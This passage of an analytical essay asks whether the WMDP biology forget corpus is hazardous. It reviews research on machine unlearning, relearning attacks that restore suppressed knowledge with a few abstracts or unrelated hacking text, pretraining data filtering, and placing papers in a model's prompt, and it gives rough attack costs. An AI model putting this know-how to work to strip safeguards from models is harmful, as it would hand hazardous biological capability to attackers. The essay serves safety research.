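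A corpus chosen by keyword contains little expert judgement to protect. If anyone could run the same search, the collection resembles the clerk's list of reports, and compiling it adds hazard only by saving a few days of work. The keywords can reflect some judgement, since an expert may know an obscure term that a newcomer doesn't. The text of the papers can be just as hazardous however they were selected.

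This case is close to WMDP's cybersecurity corpus. Li and colleagues published their search phrases and the instructions Mixtral used to rate the passages, so little about the selection is secret. The biology corpus may be more like the cybersecurity corpus than its reputation suggests. If most of its 24,500 papers came from a topic search, the main effect of restricting it is that others have to do the work of collecting the papers themselves.

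The last variation is to publish the corpus with questions written from it. The questions work as an index to a corpus that would take 12 years to read. Each shows what a specialist thought worth testing, and the wording of the answer may lead a reader back to the passage and paper it came from. The questions add little text to a training run, but they give whoever runs it a ready-made way to measure whether the model has learned the subject.

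WMDP's biology questions are public, so anyone who obtains the corpus can use them to find passages in it. Those passages are fairly mild because reviewers screened the questions, but the surrounding pages may be more sensitive.

An experiment by Li and colleagues is consistent with that suspicion but doesn't confirm it. They tested Zephyr-7B on the 122 withheld biology questions before and after unlearning from the corpus. Both times, its accuracy was similar to its accuracy on the public questions, so unlearning suppressed the more sensitive knowledge as well. This could be because the papers contain that knowledge, but the drop could also be collateral damage, like the loss of introductory virology.

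### The objection that everything is already public

The objection to all of this is that an adversary who can obtain every published item can also compile them, so restriction only inconveniences honest people. In 1956 a committee of senior retired officers, set up by the US Secretary of Defense, called the classification of compilations an "attempt to do the impossible". According to the 1992 article, pointless secrecy also makes people take justified secrecy less seriously.

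Bostrom replies that finding the right items takes effort, and that a person who points them out spares others that effort. The cost of developing WMDP's questions suggests that expert judgement can be expensive, but the team did not say how much of the money it spent on finding papers.

The strength of this reply depends on who the adversary is. The 1992 article tells officials to assume that any reader is highly qualified and knows everything already released. That is sensible for a foreign government, whose laboratories have their own specialists and would gain almost nothing from someone else's collection of papers. Lewis and colleagues agree that publishing an easily discovered hazard does little harm if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated. If they are numerous and unsophisticated, many may never make even an easy discovery on their own, so publishing it can be risky.

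This supports the idea that a compilation can be more hazardous than its parts, but it doesn't quite show that the biology corpus is. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle in which the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous to reveal. That piece may be practical skill, which scientists seldom write down. An unsophisticated attacker would gain the most from a specialist's guidance but would be the least able to extract it from 24,500 technical papers. Such attackers would need something to read the papers for them, so in their hands the corpus is dangerous mainly through a model trained on it. The first premise therefore gives the argument little support unless training on the text produces useful competence.

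Restriction can also create an attention hazard. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal something may infer that it is valuable. By putting only one corpus behind a request form, the WMDP team revealed which one worried them most. Drawing attention to the corpus does little harm if it is hard to obtain, but is foolish if copies circulate anyway.

### What AI search has changed

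AI has already greatly reduced the work of assembling a collection. In 2024, Li and colleagues used Mixtral to rate their cybersecurity passages, which spared someone who understood hacking from reading through the results of a large search. By 2025, researchers were using language models to write forget sets from scratch, which removes the need to search. AI companies now sell research assistants that run searches, read the results and return a summary with references. A company can make such a service refuse hazardous requests, but gathering and cleaning papers on a chosen topic is probably no longer a serious barrier to anyone who could fine-tune a model on them.

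Mixtral only had to decide whether a passage contained detailed instructions, which can be seen from the passage itself. Deciding whether a biology paper matters also requires knowing what else is available and which step an attacker would find hardest. Lewis and colleagues note that the crucial piece may be a technique with broad applications, and a paper describing it need not look dangerous. A tool that ranks papers by how closely they match a dangerous topic would miss it. Neither the 2024 ratings nor the machine-written forget sets test the ability to judge which papers matter.

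Researchers could use a harmless subject, such as economics, to test whether an AI search tool selects papers as well as specialists do. The specialists and the tool would each choose the papers that a newcomer most needs for some difficult task, and other specialists would compare the two selections without knowing which was which. If the tool did as well, expert selection would no longer be scarce and the first premise would be much weaker. If it did much worse, a corpus that experts had chosen paper by paper would still be worth protecting.

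Lewis and colleagues advise considering how a hazard will change over time as well as how large it is today. Better AI search makes the open literature as a whole more hazardous, because more people can find what they want in it. But it also means that any one collection adds less to the hazard, because those people have less need for somebody else's selection.

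## Fine-tuning models that already hold the knowledge

The case for restriction assumes that training on a forget corpus changes what a model can do. The size of that change depends on what the model already knew. An ordinary open-weight model still has whatever hazardous knowledge it picked up in pretraining, and a model that has been through unlearning may still have it in suppressed form. Either way, an attacker with a forget corpus would largely be training the model on things it had already learned.

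### What more training could add to an ordinary model

Li and colleagues thought that models had probably been trained on many of the open-access papers behind the biology questions, so much of the biology corpus would repeat what an ordinary model had already seen. Training on that material again can still help. A model that has learned a fraction $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest should score about $25 + 75k$ per cent on WMDP. By that formula, Zephyr-7B, which scored 63.7% in biology, had learned about half of the answers, and Yi-34B, which scored 75.3%, had learned about two thirds.

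Models unsurprisingly miss some of what was in their pretraining data, which runs to trillions of tokens. At 10,000 tokens per paper, the 24,500 papers would total 245 million tokens, or about 0.02% of one trillion. Fine-tuning on the corpus would repeat all of that text without other data to dilute it, and would add any papers that pretraining missed because they were paywalled or too recent. The score would probably rise, but nobody seems to have published by how much.

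For now, the claim that the biology corpus would make an ordinary open-weight model more dangerous is a plausible guess. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) came close to testing it in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They fine-tuned several altered versions of Zephyr-7B on WMDP text and compared the results with the original model's score, but they reported no result for fine-tuning the original. A researcher could get a first indication without any hazardous text by training an ordinary model on the WMDP team's economics textbooks and checking how far its MMLU economics scores moved.

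### WMDP's own relearning test

There is far more evidence about relearning, the return of unlearned knowledge through later fine-tuning. In the first such test on WMDP, Li and colleagues restored an unlearned model's cybersecurity score. They used Mistral-7B, the base model for Zephyr-7B, because Zephyr's chat training made it hard to fine-tune on plain text. They plotted the scores without stating them. The result dates from the paper's initial release, so it concerns CUT, not RMU.

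In an earlier version of the paper, the appendix names the cybersecurity retain corpus as the text used in the test, but the caption under the graph names the forget corpus. In version 7, both name the forget corpus, and Łucki and colleagues also describe the test that way. The difference matters because the retain corpus covers ordinary computing, so training on it could hardly have restored the score by teaching the model to hack.

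Even the forget corpus overlaps only slightly with the questions, which suggests that Mistral had kept most of the answers. But that overlap was estimated from the text, not by testing the model.

### Telling suppressed knowledge from absent knowledge

Knowledge is absent if the model never acquired it, and ideal unlearning would leave a model in the same state. An experimenter can't tell whether knowledge is absent or suppressed just by asking questions, because the model fails to answer in both cases.

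One way to test whether a model still holds the knowledge is to measure how quickly fine-tuning restores it, on the theory that relearning should take less training than learning for the first time. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that there is no reliable baseline for how little training would prove that the knowledge was still there. Some unlearning methods also deliberately slow fine-tuning, so a slow recovery doesn't prove that the knowledge was gone.

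Their own test avoids the problem by never training on the answers it checks. They make the model unlearn a set of facts that don't help anyone guess one another, then fine-tune it on most of those facts and test it on the rest. The fine-tuning can't have taught the model the test facts, so any that it now gets right more often than chance must have survived in its weights.

The test approximates a strict definition of removal:

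$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0$$

$Y$ is the true answer to a question that nobody could work out from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. $\theta$ stands for the weights after pretraining and $U(\theta)$ for the weights after unlearning. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. When it is zero, even someone who could read the unlearned weights perfectly would learn nothing about the year. Nobody can calculate mutual information for a real network, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on the held-out facts as a stand-in.

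The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, and tried three unlearning methods, including RMU. One set of facts was the years of major 20th-century events. Another used MMLU questions, divided so that the training and test questions came from different fields. Using WMDP first required removing questions that drew on the same information or tested a skill. Each experiment fine-tuned the model on 628 facts and tested it on another 157.

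The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after this training, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with all three methods, provided the unlearning had done little damage to other knowledge. On the historical dates, much of the forgotten knowledge came back even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the knowledge it was supposed to keep to 25%.

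The ratio somewhat overstates recovery because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing leaves 27.8 of a possible 35 points, or 79%, which would still be most of the knowledge.

Deeb and Roger also checked that the training wasn't teaching the answers by accident. They invented people with random birthdays and gave the test to a model that had never seen them. Its best score was 31.2%, not far above chance. When they taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which makes the facts easier to unlearn. Benchmarks built on invented facts may therefore make unlearning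 look more thorough than it would be for hazardous biology, which models learn in pretraining.

A high score on this test is good evidence that the knowledge was suppressed. A low score is weaker evidence that it is absent, because a method might hide each fact separately, in which case recovering some would not reveal the others. Deeb and Roger tried to create such a case by unlearning some people's birthdays while training the model to remember other people's. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and their test brought it back to 83%. They caution that naturally hidden knowledge might behave differently. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts.

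### How little text it takes

Łucki and colleagues measured how much text it takes to restore WMDP scores. They started from the WMDP team's published RMU version of Zephyr-7B, which scored 29.9% in biology, down from 64.4%. After fine-tuning on only the abstracts of five papers from the biology forget corpus, the model scored 62.4%, regaining 94% of the lost points.

Five abstracts can't contain the answers to several hundred biology questions, so nearly all of the recovered knowledge must have been in the weights already. The result also contradicts the WMDP paper's more encouraging findings from linear probes and a jailbreak search.

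Łucki and colleagues also unlearned biology with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a milder relative of gradient ascent. Fine-tuning on five samples raised that model's score from 29.5% to only 47.4%. They trained a third model simply to refuse questions about the subject, and five samples raised its score from 27.9% to 57.3%. By this measure RMU was easier to undo than either NPO or refusal training, although the comparison isn't exact because the samples for those two methods were multiple-choice questions that GPT-4 had written from the WMDP documents.

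A rise in a WMDP score doesn't always mean that hazardous knowledge has returned. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports relearning tests on unlearned versions of four models. In one test, gradient ascent had damaged Zephyr-7B so badly that it scored 26.3% on general questions. Fine-tuning raised its score on the forgotten subject by 16.5 points, but it also raised general accuracy to 54.5%, because the extra training had partly repaired the model. This was the only such case in the paper, and two other collapsed versions of Zephyr did not recover.

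Repairing general damage can't explain the RMU result of Łucki and colleagues. Their unlearned model scored 57.1% on MMLU before fine-tuning and 58.0% afterwards, so there was very little to repair.

It could explain part of another early result. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) used gradient ascent to unlearn both WMDP subjects from Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. They then fine-tuned the models on paragraphs of general knowledge, which GPT had written from public articles related to 15 WMDP questions. They made sure the paragraphs did not directly answer any test question. They asked the models 70 WMDP questions without the answer options and had a language model grade the replies out of ten. The average score rose from 1.27 before fine-tuning to 6.2 after it.

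This test is more realistic than multiple choice because the model has to write an answer. But the paper's sample reply from an unlearned model is barely grammatical, so some of the improvement may come from the model writing readable prose again. The grader was also a language model, which could give a high score to a relevant and confident reply that a biologist would mark as wrong.

A harmless experiment in the same paper is harder to explain away. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on the Harry Potter novels and related text, then made it unlearn them. When they fine-tuned it again on excerpts without any sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger", the model began to produce the name "Hermione Granger" again, which a return to fluent English would not explain. It did so more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, though less often after heavier unlearning.

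### Restoring biology with text about hacking

In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on how closely related documents must be to an unlearned subject to restore a model's knowledge of it. They unlearned biology and cybersecurity together from Zephyr-7B, using a variant of RMU that shifts the model's activations in a random direction. They then fine-tuned the model on five samples from one subject's forget corpus and tested it on both subjects.

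| Experiment | Text for fine-tuning | Subject tested | Original | Unlearned | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | 5 biology forget samples | Biology | 64.4 | 29.9 | 62.4 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 10 biology retain samples | Biology | 64.4 | 29.9 | 61.6 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 5 cybersecurity forget samples | Cybersecurity | 42.6 | 27.7 | 41.7 |
| Dang and colleagues | 5 biology forget samples | Biology | 63.9 | 26.8 | 59.0 |
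| Dang and colleagues | 5 cybersecurity forget samples | Biology | 63.9 | 26.8 | 58.1 |
| Dang and colleagues | 5 cybersecurity forget samples | Cybersecurity | 43.3 | 25.3 | 42.3 |
| Dang and colleagues | 5 biology forget samples | Cybersecurity | 43.3 | 25.3 | 33.6 |

Five passages about hacking, which can't have taught the model any virology, restored the biology score almost as well as five samples from the biology corpus. Biology text had a weaker effect on the cybersecurity score, recovering a little under half of what was lost.

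The most likely explanation is that the model learned one general distortion for anything resembling either forget corpus, because the unlearning training shifted the activations for both subjects in the same direction at the same layer. When the model is fine-tuned to predict hacking passages, the easiest way to improve is to undo that distortion, which would restore biology knowledge too. This would not explain why biology text did less to restore cybersecurity knowledge.

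The result depends on the direction of the shift. When Dang and colleagues replaced the random direction with one associated with truthful answers, fine-tuning on five biology samples left the biology score at about chance and lowered the MMLU score by more than seven points. With a direction associated with refusals, the biology score rose only from 26.2% to 44.8%. Dang and colleagues also tried up to 1,000 samples and conclude that a small number from either the forget or the retain corpora fully restores the knowledge, though their results show that five samples are sometimes too few.

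### Why studies disagree about unrelated text

Łucki and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples is enough to undo RMU, while Dang and colleagues find that unrelated text does not restore the knowledge. Much of this disagreement comes from how they define "unrelated". Łucki and colleagues took their ten examples from WMDP's biology retain corpus and call them unrelated because they don't contain the answers. Dang and colleagues class the same corpus as related and use Wikitext as their unrelated text.

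Both teams found that ordinary biology papers can restore hazardous biology knowledge. This fits the WMDP team's reason for not using that corpus during unlearning.

Wikitext is also an unusually weak test of whether unrelated text can restore knowledge. RMU and the variants of Dang and colleagues use it as their retain corpus, so unlearning trains the model to keep processing Wikitext as it did before. Further training on Wikitext then creates little pressure to change the part of the model that unlearning distorted. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) likewise finds that models fine-tuned on Wikitext stay well below their original WMDP scores, but it also used Wikitext as the retain corpus. A fairer test would use text from neither the forget corpus nor the retain corpus, such as recipes or court judgments.

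This explanation doesn't fit every case. When Łucki and colleagues applied NPO, their retain text included questions based on the biology retain corpus. Further fine-tuning on ten such questions still raised the biology score from 29.5% to 52.7%, about two thirds of the way back to its original level, though by the same reasoning it should have had little effect.

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) think researchers have paid too much attention to the topic of the text and too little to its form. They re-examined BLUR, a 2025 benchmark whose creators had concluded that text closer in topic restores more knowledge. BLUR's text collections differed in size, and each model trained on its collection once, so models with larger collections got more training. When Yoon and colleagues gave every model the same amount of training and took its best result, most of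 the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, meaningless Latin filler worked about as well as passages about Harry Potter.

The filler result is weaker evidence of recovered knowledge than it sounds. Yoon and colleagues measured recovery on these questions with ROUGE-L, which scores how much of the original model's wording reappears in the same order. A model that goes back to answering in complete sentences will gain some points even if it gets the facts wrong.

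Their main experiment used a stricter measure, which was whether the model could give the full names of authors it had unlearned. They used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and unlearned ten of the authors from a version of Llama-2-7B. One set of fine-tuning text contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions in the same form as the test, asking for full names, but about different authors.

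To compare the form of two sentences, they calculated

$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one sentence into the other, and $|s|$ is the length of a sentence in characters. "Cat" becomes "cart" with one insertion, and the longer word has four letters, so their similarity is $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$. The questions about different authors' names had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the other questions about the same authors.

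Questions of the same form restored more names than questions about the right authors did, with all three unlearning methods. In one gradient-ascent run, the same-form questions quickly restored names while the others restored none. The model had to produce the exact name, so fluency alone can't explain this.

The form of the training text probably explains part of the WMDP results as well. The biology retain and forget corpora both consist of PubMed papers, and Deeb and Roger trained and tested their models on multiple-choice questions throughout. But training on GitHub passages also restored biology knowledge, though they look nothing like biology papers. Unlearning seems to have changed how the model processed all the successful texts, either because they shared a subject or form with the forgotten material or because the researchers had unlearned them at the same time. This is an inference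 from several different experiments, and nobody has tested it directly.

### Whether an attacker needs the forget corpus

A forget corpus makes relearning more efficient but isn't necessary for it. In their list of what each recovery method requires, Łucki and colleagues say that access to the forget data is "not necessary, but yields superior results". Against RMU, the advantage was tiny, as ten papers from the retain corpus worked almost as well as five abstracts from the forget corpus.

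This weakens the case for restricting the biology forget corpus to protect unlearned models. The WMDP team published the biology retain corpus and the cybersecurity forget corpus, and fine-tuning on each has restored biology scores in at least one experiment. Anyone can read abstracts on PubMed. Even a perfect restriction would withhold 24,500 papers from an attacker who needs about five and could use other papers instead.

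Relearning also gives an attacker less than a reader might infer from the recovered scores. Every fine-tuned score that Dang and colleagues list is below the original model's. Anyone can download the original Zephyr-7B, so an attacker gains nothing by restoring an unlearned copy of it. Relearning is a real threat only when a developer publishes the unlearned version and keeps the original private. Even then, training on these small samples has at most returned a model to roughly its original level, and these results are little guide to what training on the whole corpus might add.

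The forget corpus could become more important if unlearning improved. A future method might survive fine-tuning on ordinary biology papers and text about hacking but fail after fine-tuning on the exact documents the developer used for unlearning. Restricting those documents would then give the model some protection. Existing methods are not that robust, though most of these experiments used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, and Dang and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might behave differently.

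Researchers need much more of the corpus than attackers do. *Does Unlearning Survive Collaboration?* used 900 documents from the corpus. Yoon and colleagues made relearning harder by rewording the forget text in many ways before unlearning. A researcher who wants to try that on hazardous biology needs the text to reword.

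## Fine-tuning models that never saw the hazardous text

Fine-tuning on five abstracts can restore an unlearned model's hazardous knowledge because that knowledge is still in its weights. If a developer filters the hazardous text out before pretraining, the model has no such knowledge to restore, so an attacker has to supply it. A forget corpus is a ready-made source. If training on a forget corpus makes a serious difference to any model, it should do so for a filtered one.

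Developers like pretraining data filtering because, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out, models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and it is hard to remove afterwards. But filtering changes only the developer's own copy of the data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) describes this problem for biological models trained on DNA. Some developers left out virology data, but other people can fine-tune the released models on whatever virology data is still on the web.

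### Why better filtering makes a corpus more valuable

Suppose a model trained on unfiltered data could answer 60 out of 100 questions about a hazardous subject. If a leaky filter reduced that to 50, an attacker who put the missing text back would gain about 10 answers. If a thorough filter reduced it to 20, the attacker could gain up to 40 from the same text.

Thorough filtering also makes easily obtained substitutes for the forget corpus ineffective, such as the ordinary biology papers and hacking passages that restored unlearned models, because those texts can't restore answers the model never learned.

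Real filters vary a good deal. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to chance, and the models kept their useful abilities. An attacker would still have had most of the original capability, and so less need for a forget corpus.

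A forget corpus probably doesn't keep getting more useful to an attacker as the training-data filter gets stricter. Journal articles are written for specialists, so a model trained without introductory virology as well might learn little from them. The attacker would then also need textbooks, which are easier to find.

### How EleutherAI built its filter

The most direct evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*, a study by EleutherAI with the UK government's AI Security Institute and researchers at Oxford. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of mostly ordinary web text. The last 50 billion contained a larger share of scientific papers and practice questions.

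The filter had two stages. In the first, the team used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, to extract technical terms from the WMDP biology forget corpus. They kept 6,178 terms that were far more typical of those papers than of general biology, and flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. In the second, they trained a small classifier to select which flagged documents to remove. Its hazardous examples were papers from the forget corpus and versions of them that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. Many of its harmless examples came from WMDP's biology retain corpus.

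The "strong" filter used only the first stage and removed everything it flagged, about 8% of the web documents and 9% of the documents in the final part of training. The "weak" filter treated the web documents the same way, but in the final part it rechecked the flagged documents with the classifier. The classifier classified nearly half of them as acceptable, which cut the share removed there to 5%. The team deliberately preferred removing too much to missing something.

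Filtering was cheap, adding less than 1% to the computing needed for training. It also cost the models little general ability:

| Model | WMDP biology, hard-to-guess questions | WMDP biology, no options shown | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

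The team used two altered versions of the WMDP test because a program that always picks the longest answer scores 46% on the original. The first version leaves out 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly without seeing the question. The second presents the four options separately and takes the one to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer.

The filtered models did about as well as chance when shown no options. They scored roughly ten points above chance on the hard-to-guess questions, so either some knowledge got through the filter or the models were picking up clues from the options. The team also checked whether the filtered models had had less practice with multiple-choice tests. Extra practice raised the filtered and unfiltered models by about two points each, so lack of practice can't explain the gap between them.

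This defence depended on the forget corpus, which supplied the terms for the filter's first stage and the main examples for its second. A developer without access to the corpus would have needed something similar to build the same filter. Restricting access therefore has a drawback that the unlearning experiments don't show.

### Fine-tuning the filtered models on the WMDP papers

EleutherAI also used the WMDP biology forget corpus for its main attack. The team fine-tuned the unfiltered and filtered models on all 24,453 papers, for up to about 300 million tokens. By the team's count, no earlier attack of this kind had used as many training examples or run for as long.

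Models trained on filtered data withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards such as circuit breaking, which developers apply to a finished model. Like RMU, circuit breaking scrambles the model's activations when a dangerous subject comes up.

The team also fine-tuned the models on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' WMDP scores did not change. Because the articles had no hazardous biology to teach the models, this clearly demonstrates the difference between suppressed knowledge, which unrelated fine-tuning can expose, and absent knowledge.

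It is less clear how far the filtered models had recovered by the end of the main attack. EleutherAI presents the scores as curves and calls the models resistant for the whole 300 million tokens. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) cites the same experiment as evidence that recovering the lost performance takes up to that much text. Both descriptions could be fair if the filtered models learned slowly and came close to the unfiltered model's original score only near the end. Either way, Stephen Casper, one of the lead researchers, overstated the result when he told the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even with further training. Training on the missing text could give it those capabilities, as it could for any other model.

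Another experiment tested whether the choice of text mattered. The team took the 80,000 documents that their classifier rated most hazardous among those the filter had removed from the final part of training. They fine-tuned the unfiltered and filtered models on either these documents or the same amount of text from the WMDP papers. The WMDP papers led to higher scores than the removed documents for both models, and the difference was especially large when no answer options were shown.

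This is the best available evidence that the WMDP collection is more useful to an attacker than text selected by a program. It is not decisive, because the WMDP questions draw on those papers, so a model trained on them has seen the source of its test questions. The other documents might have taught just as much hazardous biology that the test doesn't cover. The team also expects the difference to shrink if the attacker has everything the filter removed, not just the top-rated documents.

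A failed experiment gives another reason for caution. The team had a language model rewrite the forget corpus with deliberate errors, hoping that training on false information would make a model harder to attack. This had no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' WMDP scores. False biology shouldn't teach correct answers, but the team suspects that the documents made the models more attuned to biology and so better at exploiting clues in the test. Some of the improvement from the genuine papers may have the same cause.

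### When the text becomes the bottleneck

Three hundred million tokens is far more text than five abstracts, but still tiny compared with pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the compute for one attack on this scale costs less than $100. Training an unfiltered replacement would be far more expensive. EleutherAI's contract for its pretraining runs was worth $476,000. An attacker who already has a filtered model therefore has a strong financial reason to fine-tune it.

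The $100 estimate assumes that a suitable dataset is readily available, and Maiwald and colleagues note that it may not be. EleutherAI goes further, arguing that obtaining good text may become the main obstacle because anyone able to run a short attack could run a longer one at little extra cost. Based on WMDP's $200,000 cost, the team suggests that a comparable collection could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help.

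If that figure is right, publishing the forget corpus would remove the most expensive part of the attack. But it is a rough guess, because the WMDP budget also covered writing and checking the questions. The team also acknowledges that nobody understands how the effort put into a hazardous dataset relates to how well it works for fine-tuning. A carelessly chosen set of papers might work nearly as well as a carefully chosen one.

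### Putting the text in the prompt

An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. A language model can use information in its prompt that it never learned in training, and many AI services now search for documents and add them to the prompt automatically.

To test this, EleutherAI had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the forget corpus, then asked the models the questions with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well. Filtering had removed the knowledge but not the ability to answer questions about a text in the prompt.

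Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail even when the prompt contained the answer. But an attack that combined fine-tuning with an abstract in the prompt defeated this defence and every other one the team tried.

These questions mostly tested whether a model could find an answer in a short passage. The team intended them to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, although the instructions to Claude also asked for questions requiring solid background knowledge. Solving a practical problem could require combining many papers and noticing what they leave out, which is much harder.

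An attacker could keep the forget corpus as a private library and have a search program pick out papers for each question. This use depends more on finding the right paper than on having a large collection, and PubMed already has a search engine. The corpus would offer a smaller and more relevant library, but no new source of information.

### How much medical text a filtered model needs

Two studies used medicine as a harmless substitute for hazardous knowledge and found that filtered models caught up after training on far less text than EleutherAI's experiment used.

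Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared removing whole medical documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside documents. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. An unfiltered model needed only one seven-thousandth of the training computation to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with individual tokens removed, and about one thirtieth to match the largest trained with whole documents removed.

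They then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At the largest size, the model trained on data with individual tokens removed needed about ten times as much text as one that had unlearned medicine with RMU. The model trained on data with whole documents removed needed only about one and a half times as much as the RMU model, a much smaller advantage than EleutherAI found for document filtering over circuit breaking.

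In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi tried to strengthen document filtering. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. At regular intervals during pretraining, they took a gradient ascent step on some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting them. Ordinary training between these steps could repair accidental damage to the model's knowledge of other subjects.

For the largest model, with about 1 billion weights, this raised the amount of medical text needed to match an unfiltered model to more than twenty times what filtering alone required. For the smallest model, with 113 million weights, the amount only tripled, and the increase grew with each step up in model size. Performance on general text hardly changed. Performance on biology fell somewhat, but filtering alone had caused most of that loss.

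Glarou and Jaggi also found a variant that seemed far more effective before fine-tuning. It made the model much worse at medicine by the end of pretraining, but nearly all of the extra damage disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. How little a model knows before an attack is therefore a poor guide to how long it will stay that way under attack.

The twentyfold increase is impressive, but from a very low base. The 1-billion-parameter model caught up after roughly a hundred thousand tokens of medical text (about ten papers) with filtering alone, and after a few million tokens (a few hundred papers) with suppression. Every model in the study eventually caught up.

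In one experiment, about a hundred thousand tokens were enough to undo document filtering, while another suggests it takes something like a hundred million. The difference affects how useful the corpus is to an attacker. An attacker who needs ten papers, or even a few hundred, can collect them by hand and has little use for 24,500, but one who needs a hundred million tokens needs something about the size of the WMDP corpus.

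Much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers measured. Both medical studies recorded how much fine-tuning a model needed to predict the words of medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, while EleutherAI tested answers to specific questions. A model can get much better at predicting medical papers by learning how they are written, including their vocabulary and stock phrases, before it has learned many facts. Glarou and Jaggi's results support this explanation. On medical exam questions, their suppressed models were still behind the filtered ones when fine-tuning ended, long after they had caught up at predicting medical papers.

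The researchers in the medical studies also tried different training settings for each model and reported the ones that worked fastest, whereas EleutherAI mostly kept its settings fixed. A determined attacker would experiment too, so a model may need well under 300 million tokens to learn hazardous biology. And the medical models were smaller, so the unfiltered models they had to match probably knew less medicine than larger ones would have.

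### Protein models and the data that train them

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models trained on protein sequences instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. The models learn to predict letters that are hidden during training. Such models can help scientists predict a protein's shape or the effects of a mutation.

The team trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, some on a broad collection of proteins and others on the same collection without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and had almost no effect on their predictions for other proteins. The gap on viral proteins grew with model size because the unfiltered models kept improving and the filtered ones improved much less.

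They also measured how well the models' predictions about mutations correlated with laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.20 for the unfiltered models but only 0.07 for the filtered ones. On non-viral proteins, it rose by 0.23 for both. The filter's effect was uneven across viral families, with most of the loss on viral proteins coming from the retroviruses.

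Fine-tuning on the missing viral sequences restored average performance at every model size. Recovery cost more for larger models, but computing cost less than $80 even for the largest. In its summary of the study, the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes filtering as effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

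An earlier experiment gave similar but inconclusive evidence. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2, a genome model whose training data left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Fine-tuning improved some dual-use capabilities, but Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done. They trained both filtered and unfiltered models themselves, so they could measure which capabilities filtering removed and when fine-tuning had restored them.

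The result doesn't transfer directly to a corpus of papers, because protein sequences are easier to select and prepare. Public databases label each sequence with its source organism, so a simple query can separate the viral ones with little expert judgement, and the sequences are already in the form the model takes as input. With papers, someone has to decide which ones matter, get hold of them and extract the text. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding and preparing data out of their $80 figure. They consider that reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public, but say it may not be for other kinds of data.

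The protein models' training also matched their task closely, since they were both trained and tested on viral sequences. A language model trained on papers learns to predict papers, but answering questions or giving useful advice takes a further step. Papers can also teach a human reader directly, whereas an amino acid sequence means little to anyone without a program to analyse it.

The protein study offers some support for controlling data. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses, the damage stayed mostly within those families, so the models could not make up for the missing data by learning from other viruses. Fine-tuning on data the filter had allowed recovered part of the lost ability to predict mutations, but less than fine-tuning on the missing sequences did. If someone could keep a family's sequences from attackers, the protection might last. But nobody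 can withhold sequences that are already in public databases, or papers already on PubMed.

### One corpus and three models

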